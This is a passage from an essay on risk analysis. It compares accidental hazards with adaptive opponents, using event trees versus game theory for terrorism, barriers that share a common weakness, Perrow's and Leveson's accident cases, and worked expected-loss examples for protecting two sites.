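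DHS (2008) accepted most of the committee's conclusions but said that the criticism came close to rejecting probabilistic risk analysis. DHS also polled outside experts, including Vicki Bier. The disagreement continued in the academic literature. Rios and Rios Insua report that Barry Ezell and colleagues defended event trees for terrorism, while Louis Anthony Cox and Gerald Brown warned against modelling terrorists' actions in essentially the same way as random events.

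Defenders of event trees could reasonably reply that the probabilities in a tree can depend on the defences. An expert could estimate a 90% chance that the opponent will strike B if only A is protected. The expected loss from protecting A would then be 54, and the planner would see that protecting A was a bad idea.

The expert needs a new estimate for every combination of defences. If each of ten sites may or may not have guards, there are 1,024 combinations, and the expert is unlikely to have seen an attack under most of them. A game-theoretic model can predict the opponent's choice in each case from one set of assumptions about his goals and abilities, but if those assumptions are wrong, the predictions will be wrong. A real terrorist may misjudge which site is vulnerable, or attack a railway station because an earlier group did.

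I think the committee was right about the opponent's choice, and the defenders were right that probability is still useful. A planner who doesn't know what an opponent wants can assign probabilities to the opponent's possible aims, then work out what the opponent would do under each. Those aims probably won't change when a site hires a guard, so it makes more sense to treat them as fixed.

A single attack can also require both methods. Berman and Gavious (2006) point out that diseases seem to spread according to mathematical rules, whereas terrorists can behave rationally. A terrorist who releases smallpox may choose the city with the fewest doses of vaccine, but the virus then spreads from person to person much as it would in a natural outbreak.

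### Barriers that share a weakness

Engineers often protect people with several barriers, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Suppose a block of flats has a gas alarm, a valve that shuts off the gas, and a fan that clears it from the building. Each would fail in 1 leak out of 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all three fail is:

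1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose all three run on the building's mains electricity, which is off 0.1% of the time. They will fail together in at least 1 leak in 1,000, about 1,000 times the rate calculated by multiplication. Adding a fourth barrier with the same power supply would make almost no difference. Giving the alarm its own battery, or fitting a valve that closes when the power fails, would help much more.

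The shared supply matters even more if someone wants the building to explode, because they can cut the cable instead of waiting for a power cut. The 0.1% figure is how often the supply fails by itself, so it can't be used to estimate how often it will fail when someone is trying to disable it.

Barriers that fail independently by chance may still share a weakness that an opponent can use. If a door has two locks of the same model, one can wear out without affecting the other, but a burglar who has learned to pick the first can probably pick the second. Locks of different designs give better protection against him, even if they are no more reliable in ordinary use.

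Evolution can also find a shared weakness, without any knowledge of the defender's plan. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million can survive one drug, and the same proportion can survive another. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one cell in 10 million billion will survive both. An infection of a billion cells will almost certainly contain none, which is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. But if one cell in 100 million has a pump that expels both drugs, about ten cells in the infection will survive and can multiply.

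### Accidents that defeat independence without an opponent

Multiplying probabilities is not always safe, even when nobody is attacking. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies where parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw or can quickly understand, and where one failure leads to the next before people have time to step in.

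His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other readings made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The valve and the operators' information had failed together, which made the wrong response look right, and about half of the core melted.

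Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complicated. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a precaution came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably crashed because its software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a sign of landing and shut off the engines too early. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software followed its requirements. Nothing had broken, so an analysis based only on how often each part breaks would not have revealed the danger.

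Leveson also discusses the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. A refrigeration unit, a device for neutralising escaping gas and a tower for burning it were all out of action. The plant was losing money, and cuts in spending and maintenance had weakened all these defences. An analyst who treated the failures as independent would have missed this shared cause and called the accident an extraordinary coincidence.

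Perrow thought society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, because no amount of care would make their risks acceptable. Leveson thinks designers can prevent many accidents in such systems if they treat safety as a problem of control, which means setting limits on how equipment, operators and managers behave and checking that the limits still hold. Her approach seems more useful for most systems because it gives engineers options besides adding barriers or closing the plant.

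Similar failures can spread between systems. Logan (2026) notes that engineering risk assessment has traditionally looked at direct impacts on individual assets or systems. A power station, a water works and a hospital may each pass such an assessment, even though the hospital can't operate for long without water and the water works can't pump without power.

An accident-prone plant is still not an opponent. If engineers repair a reactor valve that a saboteur planned to exploit, only the saboteur will look for another way to cause a meltdown. But the engineers might find more of the plant's shared weaknesses by asking how a saboteur would attack it, so some methods designed for opponents also help prevent accidents.

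### How the cases respond to defences

The table places four of the cases according to what happens when people defend themselves.

| Case | Response to defences | Speed of response | Foresight | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | None | Not applicable | None | Estimates from past impacts, surveys of orbits |
| Accidental explosion | None from the gas | Not applicable | None | Failure rates, barriers without a shared weakness |
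| Evolving pathogen | Variants that survive the defence become more common | Days to years | None | Monitoring, combinations of drugs, replacement drugs |
| Bomber | Changes target, method, timing or effort | Minutes to years | Yes | Game theory, intelligence, deterrence |

The speed at which a threat changes matters only relative to the speed of the defence. Influenza viruses change enough for the World Health Organization to recommend new vaccine strains twice a year. Within one season, a health service can usually treat the virus much as it would a hazard, choosing a vaccine and estimating how many people will fall ill. Over ten years it can't, because the virus's descendants will have replaced the strain the vaccine matched. A bomber can adapt much faster, and may need only a minute to try another door after finding one locked.

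Even when evolution responds quickly, it lacks a planner's foresight, because natural selection favours whatever does better now. A bomber can read that an airport will install new scanners next year and prepare for them. He can also stay quiet until the guards relax, or accept a failed attack that teaches him how the alarms work. Bacteria can't prepare for a drug that a company has announced, though some may already resist it by luck or because they have been exposed to a similar one. So doctors can hold a new drug in reserve and expect it to stay effective for longer.

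A threat that lacks foresight isn't always easier to defeat. A large infection contains billions of cells and produces many variants at once, while a bomber may have time for only a few plans and might give up. Warning signs and decoys work only on something that can form expectations, so the foresight that makes the bomber dangerous also gives the defender more ways to influence him. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* reflects this difference. For a known adversary it suggests game theory and deception, and for a hazard that people can contain, it suggests limiting the area or time affected.

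### Should responsiveness decide the method?

These cases suggest that planners should choose their methods based more on how a threat responds to defences than on whether anyone intends the harm. A bomber who sets a timer and flies abroad still intends to kill the residents, but the police can save them by emptying the building, as they would for a gas leak. Resistant bacteria have no intentions, but a hospital that assumed a drug would stay as effective as it was in its first year would repeat the planner's mistake at site A. A machine whose goal doesn't account for people could likewise get around a barrier without aiming to kill anyone.

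Even a safety-conscious factory can contain a threat that responds to safety measures. Suppose managers fit a guard to a machine, and it slows the work. Staff with targets to meet may remove the guard, and if managers bolt it down, staff may find a way to hold it open. Nobody wants an injury, but each workaround brings the danger back. An analyst who looked only for people with bad intentions would miss this threat.

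One reason to keep asking about intention is that it can warn us before we have seen any response. If the police find a plan to bomb a station, they can conclude that the bomber might get round the guards without having to watch him do it first. Intention is good evidence here, but it has to be combined with evidence of ability, since someone who wants to destroy a city but has no means of doing so may be less dangerous than a careless chemist.

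Rivers are a more awkward case, because they have no aims, yet where they flood depends on the defences. If engineers raise one stretch of a flood wall by two metres and leave the next as it was, the water comes over the lower stretch. They have to keep the wall level, just as the planner facing an opponent had to equalise the losses at A and B. A flood therefore only partly fits the definition used so far, in which a hazard's behaviour doesn't depend on the defences set against it.

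I don't think this undermines responsiveness as the test, since engineers build the wall level because of how the water responds. It does show that responsiveness is a matter of degree. Engineers can calculate where the water will go for each design, and then use the ordinary probability of a flood. They don't have to plan for new methods of getting over the wall or for a flood timed to when nobody is on duty, as they might with a human attacker. The longer and less predictable the list of possible responses, the less a planner can rely on a probability estimated in advance.

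Planning for the worst case can also make sense when a threat doesn't respond to the plan. Protecting only A gave an expected loss of 30 because the hazard was equally likely to strike either site. If it actually strikes B three times out of four, the expected loss is 45, and the split is better because it leaves a loss of 37.5 whichever site is struck. A planner with no idea of the probabilities might choose the split for this reason. Planners therefore need to consider how good their estimates are as well as whether the threat responds. Better records can correct a wrong estimate of where storms strike, but an opponent may change his plan as soon as the planner acts on the records.

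Often a planner doesn't know which kind of threat is present. Suppose fires have broken out at several warehouses, and they could be accidents or arson. Let q be the probability that the next fire is the work of someone who will pick the site where it does the most damage. Otherwise it is equally likely to start at A or B. Protecting only A then gives an expected loss of:

30(1 − q) + 60q = 30 + 30q

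The split gives 37.5 whatever q is, so it is better when q is above 25%. Below that, the planner should protect only A, even though there may well be an arsonist. An arsonist who always burns the same warehouse out of spite wouldn't count towards q, because guarding one site wouldn't send him to the other.
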